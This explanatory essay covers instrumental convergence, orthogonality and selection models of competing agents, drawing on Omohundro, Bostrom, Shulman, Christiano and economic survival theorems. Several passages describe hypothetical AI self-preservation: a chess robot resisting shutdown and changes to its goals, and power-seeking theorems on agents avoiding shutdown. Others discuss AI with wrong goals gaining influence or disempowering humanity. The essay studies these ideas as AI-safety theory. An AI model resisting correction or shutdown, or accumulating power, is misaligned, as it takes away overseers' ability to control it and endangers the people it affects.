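# Selection for effective methods and convergence in evolving intelligence

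## The claim and the ideas behind it

Agents that use effective methods tend to outlast and outgrow agents that do not, whatever their final goals. An agent is anything that chooses actions for their results, such as an animal, a company or a chess program. If this tendency is strong, intelligences that evolve in competition with one another should become more alike over time. Philosophers, evolutionary theorists and AI safety researchers disagree about how alike they would become, and in particular about whether they would come to want similar things or only act in similar ways.

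Arbital is an online reference work on AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. Its entry *Instrumental convergence* compares an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible with one that wants as many diamonds as possible, to show that agents can need the same things even when their goals have little in common. A diamond may contain no iron, but both agents need matter and energy, do better with more knowledge of physics and engineering, and have to survive long enough to do the work. Someone who saw only the early stages, such as the mines and power lines, might have trouble telling the agents apart.

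A terminal goal, or final end, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to achieve something else. For the paperclip maker, paperclips are a terminal goal and iron ore is an instrumental one. The same thing can be either, as money is instrumental for most people and terminal for a miser. Conduct alone is therefore a poor guide to an agent's terminal goals. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket, but they bought it because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets.

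### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro worked out what this implies for machines. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. His argument starts from the economists' model of rational choice. A rational agent has a utility function, which scores possible futures by how much the agent prefers them, and a probability distribution, which represents its beliefs. It takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

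Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, added a physical premise to this. Any activity uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work), and more of these helps with almost any goal. Omohundro derives four drives from this, which are the same whether an agent seeks money, peace or victory at chess. The agent will try to use its resources more efficiently, preserve itself, acquire more resources, and find new subgoals that raise its utility. Omohundro calls the last drive creativity.

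Self-preservation is the easiest drive to see. Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a robot with the goal of playing good chess has a reason to stay on, even without any fear of death, because it can't play once someone turns it off. The same reasoning applies to the goal itself. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argues that the chess robot would resist a change to its utility function that made it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The list of drives has changed over the years (the 2013 list has self-improvement in place of creativity, which was on the 2007 list), so it is safer to read it as a set of worked examples than as a complete list.

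### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) pairs this reasoning with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any terminal goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with possible agents at nearly every point on the graph. Bostrom's examples include a mind that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating the decimals of pi. There are a few exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

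The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that agents with very different terminal goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental ones. Bostrom names five: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals (which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity), cognitive enhancement, better technology, and more resources. Each comes with substantive qualifications. An agent may change its own goals to win the trust of trading partners. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. The sea squirt larva even digests part of its own brain after fixing itself to a rock. A latecomer may find that rivals already hold everything worth acquiring. Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People in modern societies have no drive to file tax returns, for example, though filing them is a fairly convergent instrumental goal.

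Arbital's entry gives the thesis a semi-formal shape. Write U for an agent's utility function, π for a policy (a full plan of action) and E[U | π] for the utility the agent expects from following π. An efficient agent chooses

π* = argmax E[U | π],

that is, the policy for which the expected utility is greatest. Now divide all policies into a class X, say those that gather resources, and the rest. X is instrumentally convergent if π* falls inside X for the great majority of utility functions. As an arbitrary threshold, the entry proposes 90 per cent of the workable utility functions that a program of between 20 and 1,000 bits can express. Nobody could list that many programs, so the percentage remains a matter of judgement. The definition is useful all the same. It makes plain that U need not mention X anywhere, so an agent can gather resources without placing any value on having them. It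 also sets a fairly high bar, because X has to beat the alternatives and not merely beat doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but that does not make it a good buy when someone else sells one for $400.

### Possible goals and likely goals

Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* likewise treats it as the claim that, for a given goal, at least one possible highly intelligent agent has that goal. A stronger form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient. If aliens offered a person a fortune for every paperclip, the person would have no special trouble working out how to make many, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason just as well.

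Some people doubt even the strong form. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on that entry to some readers' 99 per cent confidence in it. He takes seriously the possibility that only some goals can stay stable in a powerful agent that reflects on itself with limited computing power, and he suspects that human values would be less likely to survive than the goal of making paperclips.

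*Empirical orthogonality* is the claim that arbitrary goals remain likely in the agents that actual training, competition and self-modification produce. The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace introduced the distinction between logical and empirical orthogonality in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026), which grants the logical claim and attacks the empirical one. The two claims need different kinds of support. One argument for the logical claim is that the space of possible minds is so large that it must contain almost any kind of mind. That may be true, but Arbital concedes that a sceptic can reply that the same argument yields minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. The argument also gives no idea how often either kind of mind would arise. Facts about selection cannot show that a paperclip maximiser is impossible, but they may show that one is unlikely to arise.

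### Selection without genes

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory of natural selection to three conditions: members of a population differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents in ways that affect success (heredity), and some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others. In the 1970 paper, parents pass on fitness itself, whereas heredity in a 1978 restatement covers traits in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry presents both versions.

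These conditions don't require genes. Lewontin, an evolutionary geneticist, pointed out that offspring could just as well resemble their parents because of culture. The conditions don't require scarcity either. Selection still acts on two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use if one divides faster than the other.

One of Lewontin's cases involves molecules instead of organisms. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed RNA with a copying enzyme and the raw materials for more RNA, and copying errors produced mutants. In the presence of a chemical that slows copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1 minutes. With unlimited materials, an hour at those rates would increase the ratio of mutants to originals about 40,000-fold. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. Effectiveness always depends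 on surroundings, for agents as much as for molecules.

The conditions also have a gap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the philosopher Samir Okasha noticed that a population can satisfy the requirements on reproduction and heredity separately and still not change, if the parents with the most offspring are not the ones whose offspring take after them. Okasha therefore requires a positive covariance between how many offspring a parent has and the average character of those offspring. For agents, this means that success has to go together with passing on whatever produced it. For example, a successful firm doesn't help spread its methods if they are lost when its founder dies.

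The fitness of a type of agent is the rate at which it produces copies or descendants, or gains resources under its control, compared with its rivals. This definition is broader than most biologists would prefer, since it includes empires and companies that grow without clearly reproducing. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich class these as marginal cases of natural selection. They also stress that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and that complex adaptations require more.

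### Two routes to the same method

An agent may reason its way to a useful method. The chess robot, for example, reasons that it can't play chess without power, so it guards its power supply. Alternatively, agents that lack the method may disappear, leaving survivors that have it whether or not they understand what it is for. Boudry and Friederich keep these two arguments apart, since the argument from reasoning would apply even to a machine with no evolutionary history. Others blend them. Slides from Self-Aware Systems (2009), Omohundro's company, go straight from the theorem that irrational agents can be exploited to the conclusion that competition pushes systems toward economic rationality.

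Natural selection and self-modification are worth separating because they fail in different circumstances. In the 2007 talk, Omohundro described a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours, and came back every day for a month. If such bumpers had been common while the species evolved, males that ignored them would have left more offspring than males that fought them. There were no such bumpers, so the weakness stayed. Selection removes only mistakes that have reduced survival or reproduction. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself can look for mistakes in advance, and Omohundro expects it to remove as many as it can.

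Bostrom is less sure that an agent would make its beliefs consistent. An agent with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, but only if it meets a bookmaker clever enough to offer them. An agent that expects no such bookmaker gains little from making its beliefs consistent, and doing so takes effort. So reasoning, too, tends to stop improving an agent's beliefs when the agent expects no further benefit.

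Reasoning and selection can also produce different motives. An agent that adopts a method through reasoning can drop it when it no longer helps, as a chess program protects its pawns until sacrificing one would win the game. Selection often produces a lasting motive instead. People eat because they are hungry, usually without first reasoning that they would otherwise starve.

### Methods, structure and ends

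The claim that intelligences will become alike can mean at least three things. *Convergence of methods* means that agents come to act alike, *convergence of structure* means that they develop similar cognitive machinery, and *convergence of ends* means that they come to want the same things. Evidence for convergence of methods is by far the easiest to find, and it is easy to mistake for evidence of the other two.

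Intelligences can converge on the same method even when their internal structures differ. An ideal paperclip maximiser would investigate the world by calculating the value of information, meaning how many more paperclips it could expect to make if it knew some fact. Humans also investigate the world, but largely out of curiosity, an emotion that Arbital traces to a long period of evolution when their ancestors learned by reinforcement and did not plan ahead.

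Intelligent systems can converge on the same structure without converging on the same goals. Omohundro (2007) argues in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* that self-improvement leads systems to a single architecture, the rational agent of economics, which keeps its beliefs separate from its preferences. The architecture does not determine the preferences, so one such agent might devote everything to earning money and another to world peace. Bostrom's paper gives the example of Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, whose brains would look nearly identical side by side, down to the types of neuron. Bostrom's point is that the two were close neighbours in the space of possible minds, so the example shows that much the same machinery allows very different lives, but not that it would serve any goal whatever.

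Convergence of ends is the strongest claim, and few people defend it. The best-known defender is the British philosopher Nick Land, whose post *Against Orthogonality*, quoted in Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*, rejects the idea that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence". Land's position is a form of *diagonality*, the view that terminal goals converge as intelligence increases. lumpenspace develops it into the argument that agents that value intelligence for its own sake have a competitive advantage over agents that use it to serve something else. Both expect goals to converge on more intelligence rather than on human morality, and lumpenspace says outright that such a mind might be wholly indifferent to whether humans survive.

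## How selection can favour the same methods whatever agents want

Whether agents that value only intelligence would outcompete the rest depends on what it costs an agent to want something else. The replicator equation, which Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, credits to Taylor and Jonker (1978), gives a way to calculate that cost. It tracks the shares of different types in a population when some types grow faster than others. Write xᵢ for the share of type i, and fᵢ for its fitness, which here is the factor by which its resources multiply in one period. Its share in the next period is

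xᵢ′ = xᵢ · fᵢ / f̄,

where f̄ is the average fitness of the population, with each type weighted by its share. A type with above-average fitness gains share and a type with below-average fitness loses it. The equation assumes that each type passes on its traits unchanged, which the more general Price equation does not.

Suppose three agents start with equal resources, and resources grow by 5 per cent each period. One agent wants paperclips and another wants diamonds, but for now both reinvest everything. The third wants statues, and at the end of each period it spends 1 per cent of its resources on them. The first two have a fitness of 1.05, and the statue maker has a fitness of 0.99 × 1.05, or 1.0395. After one period the paperclip and diamond makers each hold 33.4 per cent of all resources, and the statue maker holds 33.1 per cent. After 100 periods the statue maker holds about 15 per cent,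 and after 500 about 0.3 per cent.

The ratio of the statue maker's resources to either rival's is easier to follow than the shares. It shrinks by a factor of 0.99 each period, so it falls to about 37 per cent of its initial value after 100 periods (0.99¹⁰⁰) and to about 0.7 per cent after 500. The growth rate cancels out, so these figures would be the same if resources grew by 50 per cent a period. For a small fractional loss c per period, the ratio after t periods is roughly e^(−ct) of its initial value. The length of the contest therefore matters as much as the size of the loss, and even a tiny loss can be ruinous if it lasts long enough.

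The paperclip maker and the diamond maker keep equal shares for as long as both keep reinvesting, because the equation has no term for what either of them wants. Selection works against spending on a goal, but the goal doesn't affect an agent's share until the agent spends something on it.

After 100 periods the statue maker still has 48 times the resources it started with, and it has spent about 12.5 times its starting resources on statues. Its small share is a problem only if rivals can use their larger shares against it, or if everyone is competing for something in fixed supply, such as land. But it could have had more statues by waiting, because an agent that reinvested everything for 100 periods would have about 131 times its starting resources, while the statue maker's spending and remaining wealth total about 61 times. So an agent that values statues equally whenever they are made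 has a reason to delay making them, even without rivals.

### Putting an end off until later

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman applied this reasoning to the colonisation of space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into places where many people lead happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could also expand at close to top speed and start making people happy after they had reached the most distant galaxies within range.

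The disadvantage of this plan is that each probe must carry an extra instruction about what to do at the end. A self-replicating probe already needs a control program, star maps and a large library of technology. Shulman suggested that the instruction might add one part in a billion to this data, and might slow the probe by about one part in a trillion, since most of its mass isn't data storage. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts. Meteorite strikes and uneven distances between stars would make a bigger difference.

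Even a handicap of one part in a trillion would add up over an unlimited distance. Shulman answered that the distance is limited because the universe is expanding. Only galaxies within a few billion light years are reachable, so the contest ends before the handicap can grow. Early on, the Eudaimonians may benefit from burning whole star systems for a little more speed, but the limit also means they can eventually stop. As the reachable universe fills up, fewer new colonies depend on that speed, and nobody has a reason to burn the last systems.

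The economist Robin Hanson accepted that a patient civilisation could do this, but pointed out that it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that patience. He also expected digital systems to copy their instructions far more faithfully than organisms copy genes, because they can compare redundant copies and correct errors. The argument relies heavily on this accuracy, because a probe that lost the instruction to stop would keep expanding while the others stopped.

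It also requires that the Eudaimonians can hold what they have won. If a settled system needed all its resources for defence, it would never be safe to start using them for anything else. Shulman thought the great distances between stars would help defenders, although the need for defence might rule out very slow plans, such as drawing on a system's energy over trillions of years.

Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) described a similar idea in general terms in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that, for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power that can serve many different goals later. For example, if the AI can get ahead by building factories, people with their own AI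 systems can build factories too.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. Suppose the second player at noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, since having an extra mark on the board never hurts a player. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. This proof depends on the players having the same moves available. People and machines in a contest may not have the same moves, so Christiano treats strategy-stealing as an assumption to use in arguments and a condition that researchers could try to bring about.

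The clearest failures involve ends that can't wait. People who want to keep their parents alive have to spend money on food and medicine now, and an agent that wants nobody to suffer this year can't make up for this year's suffering a billion years from now. Such agents are in the statue maker's position. Christiano approximates by counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. People who care less about the long term would then lose influence once, and the contest would continue as before. In the replicator equation, a one-time loss has a much smaller effect than a continuing one. An agent that spends 10 per cent of its resources once and then reinvests everything keeps 90 per cent of its initial ratio to its rivals indefinitely. The statue maker, which spends 1 per cent each period, falls below 90 per cent after 11 periods.

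In the comments on Christiano's post, the cryptographer Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could cost much of the value of the future, if people would on reflection have wanted to give the long term more weight. Dai also doubted that people could copy the winning strategy. If the strategy is subtle, they may not understand it, and an AI that defers to their present wishes would act on their mistakes. Christiano replied that such an AI should act on what its users actually want, including their wish to gain influence and stay in control of it, and not on narrow instructions such as starting a car company. But Christiano accepted that some people may hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seems like a good idea at the time, which would increase the share of influence behind those goals.

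Strategy-stealing therefore supports convergence of methods only among agents that are patient, competent and able to keep their goals intact while they wait. Competition need not destroy every value except the pursuit of power, because such an agent can keep its other values and act on them once the contest ends. If new rivals could always appear, an agent that waited until it was safe would never act on those values.

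### Firms that survive without knowing why

Agents can also arrive at a winning method without any plan. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues this for business firms. A firm that makes a profit stays in business, and one that keeps losing money disappears, whatever either was trying to do. Alchian imagines travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol moved to another road, the travellers stranded there could set off again, and traffic would shift to that road even though no traveller had switched roads.

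Alchian stressed that firms need positive profits to survive, not the highest possible profits, so they only have to do better than their actual competitors. Long survival also doesn't prove that a firm has a good method. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would be playing after a thousand years. Since these pairs would last by luck rather than skill, we can learn little from a business that has lasted a century unless we know how many businesses started.

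The economist Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which are usually densest where there is most sun, as if each leaf had worked out the best position, because more leaves grow where there is light. In the same way, Friedman argued, firms that happen to act like well-informed profit maximisers gain resources and expand, so economists can treat firms as if they maximised profits. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, reply that selection can only work on behaviour that is already present, so it can't favour profit maximisers if no firm maximises profits.

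Even when maximisers are present, they may lose. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner (1999) in which a firm's owners choose how much of its earnings to take as dividends and how much to leave in the business. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out so much that its reserves never rise above a certain level, so a long enough run of bad luck eventually bankrupts it. A firm that kept more money back would be more likely to survive, so the market can favour such firms even though they serve their owners less well. Dividends play the same role here as statues did in the example of the statue maker.

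A further complication is that firms change the conditions in which they compete. As efficient firms grow, they produce more, which changes prices and can make a different kind of firm the most profitable. In work from 2002 that Blume and Easley summarise, a market where firms reinvest their profits need not reach a settled state, and inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones.

### Which investors keep their wealth

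Economists have obtained sharper results for investors, who bet against one another directly. In the simplest case, a bettor faces the same odds repeatedly, and wealth grows fastest if the bettor maximises its expected logarithm, a method called the Kelly rule. Asset markets are harder to analyse because the odds are prices, which depend on what everyone else does. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, summarises a 1992 result by Lawrence Blume and David Easley. Among investors who save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of the next period's outcomes eventually hold all the wealth. If nobody uses that rule, the investors with the most accurate beliefs may not end up with the most wealth.

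Sandroni then let investors choose how much to save. If they are equally patient and some of them have correct beliefs, only investors with correct beliefs survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a broad class of economies with complete markets, and showed that only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives in them. A discount factor measures patience. An investor with a discount factor of 0.99 values a benefit one period from now at 99 per cent of the same benefit today.

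Markets are complete when people can trade a claim on every possible outcome. If the only uncertain event each period is a coin toss, for instance, there has to be one asset that pays one unit after heads and nothing after tails, and another that does the reverse. False beliefs are costly in such a market. Someone who believes that a fair coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time is certain that the long-run frequency of heads will be 60 per cent. That person will gladly sell claims on futures in which it turns out to be 50 per cent, which are the futures that actually happen.

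Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine patience and accuracy in a single number, the survival index. For investor i it is

sᵢ = log βᵢ − I(ρ, ρᵢ),

where βᵢ is the discount factor, ρ is the true probability distribution and ρᵢ is the investor's belief about it. The second term is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the belief, given by

I(ρ, ρᵢ) = Σ ρ(s) log [ρ(s) / ρᵢ(s)],

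with the sum taken over the possible outcomes s. It is zero when the belief is exactly right and grows as the belief gets worse. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that their consumption falls towards zero. Having the highest index is necessary for survival but doesn't guarantee it when several investors tie.

Two investors, Ann and Bob, have different beliefs about a fair coin. Ann correctly believes that heads has a probability of 0.5, and her discount factor is 0.96. Bob believes that heads has a probability of 0.6, and his discount factor is 0.99. Bob's relative entropy is ½ log(0.5/0.6) + ½ log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020 with natural logarithms. The table adds Cara, who is as patient as Bob but more mistaken.

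| Investor | Believed chance of heads | Discount factor | Log of discount factor | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.50 | 0.96 | −0.041 | 0 | −0.041 |
| Bob | 0.60 | 0.99 | −0.010 | 0.020 | −0.030 |
| Cara | 0.65 | 0.99 | −0.010 | 0.047 | −0.057 |

Bob has the highest index, so Ann vanishes even though she is right. Ann would win against Cara alone. With these discount factors, a patient investor can beat Ann while believing that the probability of heads is anywhere between about 0.38 and 0.62.

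If Ann and Bob both have logarithmic utility, the result is close to the statue example. Such an investor consumes a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each period, so Ann consumes 4 per cent and Bob consumes 1 per cent. Bob gains from saving more but loses some of that gain through bad bets. After 100 tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, the ratio of Ann's consumption to Bob's would be about 35 per cent of its initial value. As Bob comes to dominate the market, the price of a claim on heads approaches 0.6 and stays wrong. Selection for effective agents therefore does not always favour accurate beliefs, because patience can make up for error.

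Attitude to risk has no place in the index, and the reason lies in how people trade in a complete market. They go on trading until nobody can gain without someone else losing. At that point, the ratio of Ann's marginal utility (what one more unit of consumption is worth to her) to Bob's satisfies

u′_A / u′_B = k · (β_B / β_A)ᵗ · (P_B / P_A),

where k is a constant, t is the number of periods, and P_A and P_B are the probabilities that Ann and Bob assigned in advance to the tosses that actually occurred. The logarithm of the right-hand side, divided by t, settles down to the difference between Bob's index and Ann's. The index is higher for Bob, so Ann's marginal utility grows without limit compared with his.

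Bob's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because he can't consume more than the economy's limited supply of goods. Ann's must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if her consumption shrinks towards zero. If Ann were more cautious, her utility function would have a different shape and her consumption would follow a different path, but it would still shrink towards zero. Her discount factor matters because its effect compounds every period.

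This theorem is the most exact version of the idea that selection favours the same methods whatever agents want, but it covers only some of what they might want. The utility function in these models describes how much satisfaction a person gets from different amounts of one good, and the theorem shows that its shape doesn't affect who survives. But how much a person cares about the future is also part of what they want, and selection acts on it directly. So even in these models, agents become more alike in that preference.

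Market shares follow the replicator equation. Norman shows that when investors are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, an investor's fitness is the probability they assigned to the outcome that occurred. An investor gains share when that probability is higher than the market's average. Norman is mainly interested in cases where beliefs help bring about the outcome. In one example, one investor believes that outcome 0 has a probability of 0.6, and the other believes the same of outcome 1. The real probabilities depend on which outcome the market's average belief favours. If the first outcome is 0, the first investor's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the average belief shifts to favour 0, and 0 becomes more likely. On average the first investor then takes over. If the first outcome is 1, the second investor is favoured instead. Selection in such a market makes agents alike within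 one history, but a chance event at the start can decide which belief they end up sharing.

The theorems also depend on conditions that real economies may not meet. Blume and Easley explain that when markets are incomplete, over-optimistic investors can push up the price of an asset until well-informed investors prefer to consume more now and save less, a sensible choice that can nevertheless wipe them out. In *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, Blume and Easley (2010) add that selection for correct beliefs can fail when total consumption grows too quickly, or when patience and beliefs are correlated, as they are for Ann and Bob. The condition on growth makes the theorem hard to apply to an expanding civilisation, because the argument about Ann relied on an upper limit to what Bob could consume. Physics may eventually impose such a limit, but much could happen before anyone reaches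 it.

### Methods that reasoning would favour

A separate body of work asks what agents would choose if they simply did whatever best served their goals. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about this for agents in Markov decision processes. These are models in which an agent moves among a set of states, its next state depends only on its present state and action, and a reward function gives each state a score. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, sets out their definition of power. The power of a state s is

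POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where γ is the discount rate, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best plan can obtain from s onwards, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. In words, a state has a lot of power if an agent that starts there can do well by many different standards.

For example, suppose an agent must choose between being off for ever and going through a door that leads to two rooms where it can stay. The scores 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and in four of them the highest score is behind the door. A patient agent would avoid shutdown in those four cases. With 99 rooms behind the door, it would do so in 99 per cent of cases.

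Turner and colleagues generalised this kind of counting. If one state offers every option that another does, apart from relabelling, plus others, it has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. Under some further conditions, the action that keeps more options open also tends to be the best one. Shutdown is usually a poor choice because a machine that is off has only one future. Later theorems relaxed the assumption that the agent chooses perfectly. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar, who argued that an agent that learns some goal consistent with its training would be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

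The theorems about keeping options open prove less about real agents than their titles may suggest. Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would actually pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but the theorems do not settle how far an agent would go. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

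The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that if we know nothing about an agent's desires, we can expect only a few biases in its choices: towards keeping options open, preserving its present desires, and leaving less to chance. According to Clark, Gallow finds no general bias towards survival and thinks we should give no better than even odds that the agent will choose what promotes its survival. The size of the other biases depends on how we assign probabilities to possible desires. Clark replies that some conclusions do not require such probabilities. If a goal requires an agent to keep working for a year, being shut down after a month makes success less likely, whatever other goals are possible. Clark concedes that this shows the direction of an incentive but not its strength.

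Selection avoids the dispute over how to count possible desires. The replicator equation uses the growth rates of the agents that exist, so it doesn't matter how many conceivable agents would have chosen otherwise. Even if only one agent in a thousand starts with a method that makes it grow faster, its descendants can come to hold nearly everything. But selection can only spread a method that some agent already has, whereas a reasoning agent might invent one. Because selection favours the survival of a lineage, it doesn't generally favour self-preservation. An agent that makes many copies and then shuts down can have more descendants than one that guards its own power supply.

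Thorstad also complains that these arguments treat AI systems as wise fools, clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough for a crude model of learning to describe. This objection has little force against arguments from selection, which apply even to bacteria and Alchian's travellers. A related complaint, that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, matters more for selection. Fitness depends on surroundings, and where people decide which programs to copy, their choices are a large part of those surroundings. If customers prefer programs that accept being switched off, those programs could spread faster than ones that resist.

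Selection also leaves the question of degree open, because an agent has to outgrow only its actual rivals, which may take much less than control of everything. Scruples like Thorstad's about robbing banks survive selection easily when robbery is unprofitable, and police exist largely to keep it unprofitable. Where robbery is profitable, selection makes the problem harder than the theorems do. Thorstad suggests some simple safeguards, such as having an AI estimate how likely people are to judge an action catastrophic and ignore actions that score badly. A designer with a single machine may need to install such a safeguard only once, but in a competitive population, a safeguard that uses 1 per cent of its owner's resources each period reduces the owner's share as much as spending that amount on statues would.

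## Why selection needs a continuing source of variation

Selection can change how common a trait is only while agents differ in it. For example, a safeguard that uses 1 per cent of its owner's resources each period is a handicap only if some rivals do without it. If every agent has the same safeguard, they all grow more slowly and none loses share.

The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, makes this exact. Let z be any trait with a numerical value, such as the percentage of its resources that an agent spends on statues, and let w be fitness. A bar marks a population average and Δ marks a change from one generation to the next. Then

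w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

The covariance Cov(w, z) is the part of the change that comes from selection. It is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to be fitter, negative if they tend to be less fit, and zero if the trait or fitness is the same for everyone. The second term, the transmission term, is the average difference between parents and their own descendants, weighted by the parents' fitness. Frank (2012) explains in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that this term covers everything other than selection, from copying mistakes to lightning strikes.

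In *The Price Equation Since Price*, Mann (2025) retells one of Price's examples. A shopper picks the best apples at a grocer's, so the apples in the basket are better on average than the grocer's whole stock. The covariance term measures that improvement, while the transmission term measures any damage the shopper does by bruising the fruit while choosing.

The statue maker and its two rivals show how easily transmission can outweigh selection. At the start, the three agents spend an average of 0.3333 per cent of their resources on statues. One period of selection reduces this to 0.3311 per cent, a fall of 0.0022 percentage points. If careless copying also made every agent spend 0.01 percentage points more each period, the average would rise despite selection.

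### How selection uses up variation

With only two types in a population, the replicator equation takes a simple form. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, writes the change in the first type's share as

Δq₁ = q₁ q₂ (R₁ − R₂) / R̄,

where q₁ and q₂ are the two shares, R₁ and R₂ are the average numbers of copies each type leaves, and R̄ is the average for the population. The product q₁q₂ is largest when the types are equally common and close to zero when either is rare.

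Suppose one type leaves 3 per cent more copies than the other and starts as 1 per cent of the population. Its share grows by 0.03 percentage points in the first generation. By generation 155 it makes up about half the population and is gaining 0.74 points a generation. It reaches 99 per cent in generation 311, when its gain is back to 0.03 points. After another 311 generations, only about one member in a million belongs to the other type, and the proportions barely change. Average fitness can never rise above that of the better type unless a new, fitter variant appears.

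Fitness is a trait, so it can take the place of z in the Price equation. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so selection raises average fitness by Var(w)/w̄ per generation. In the example, that is about 0.02 per cent at the halfway point and less than 0.001 per cent by generation 311. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published a version of this result in 1930 as the fundamental theorem of natural selection. His version includes only the part of the variance that comes from adding up the average effects of separate genes.

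The theorem describes only the direct effect of selection, with the surroundings held fixed. This effect can't be negative, because a variance can't be negative, but average fitness can still fall if the surroundings change. *The purpose of adaptation* gives an example in which selfish individuals always do better than their neighbours. Selection makes selfishness more common, which raises average fitness directly, but everyone then has more selfish neighbours. The second effect is larger, so average fitness falls.

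Fisher recognised this limit. In a passage quoted in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), he set the gains from selection against the "deterioration" of a population's living and non-living surroundings. According to *Host–parasite coevolution*, he thought that evolution in other species probably mattered more than changes in climate. For competing agents, the surroundings also include better rivals. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect only that selection will favour whatever does better than the alternatives present at the time, not that the population will become better off.

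### Why competition and copying are not enough

Perry Metzger, whom Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes, predicted that natural selection would continue into the indefinite future, because it operates wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, thought this left out the most important question, which is how much selection there would be. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues from the Price equation that selection builds complex adaptations only under a longer list of conditions:

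- Some entities make copies of themselves.
- They differ substantially in their characteristics.
- They differ substantially in how much they reproduce.
- The same characteristics keep going together with success.
- Descendants inherit those characteristics accurately over many generations.
- New individuals often replace a large part of the population.
- All of this continues through many rounds.

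The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* adds continuing sources of new variation, which the original list leaves implicit.

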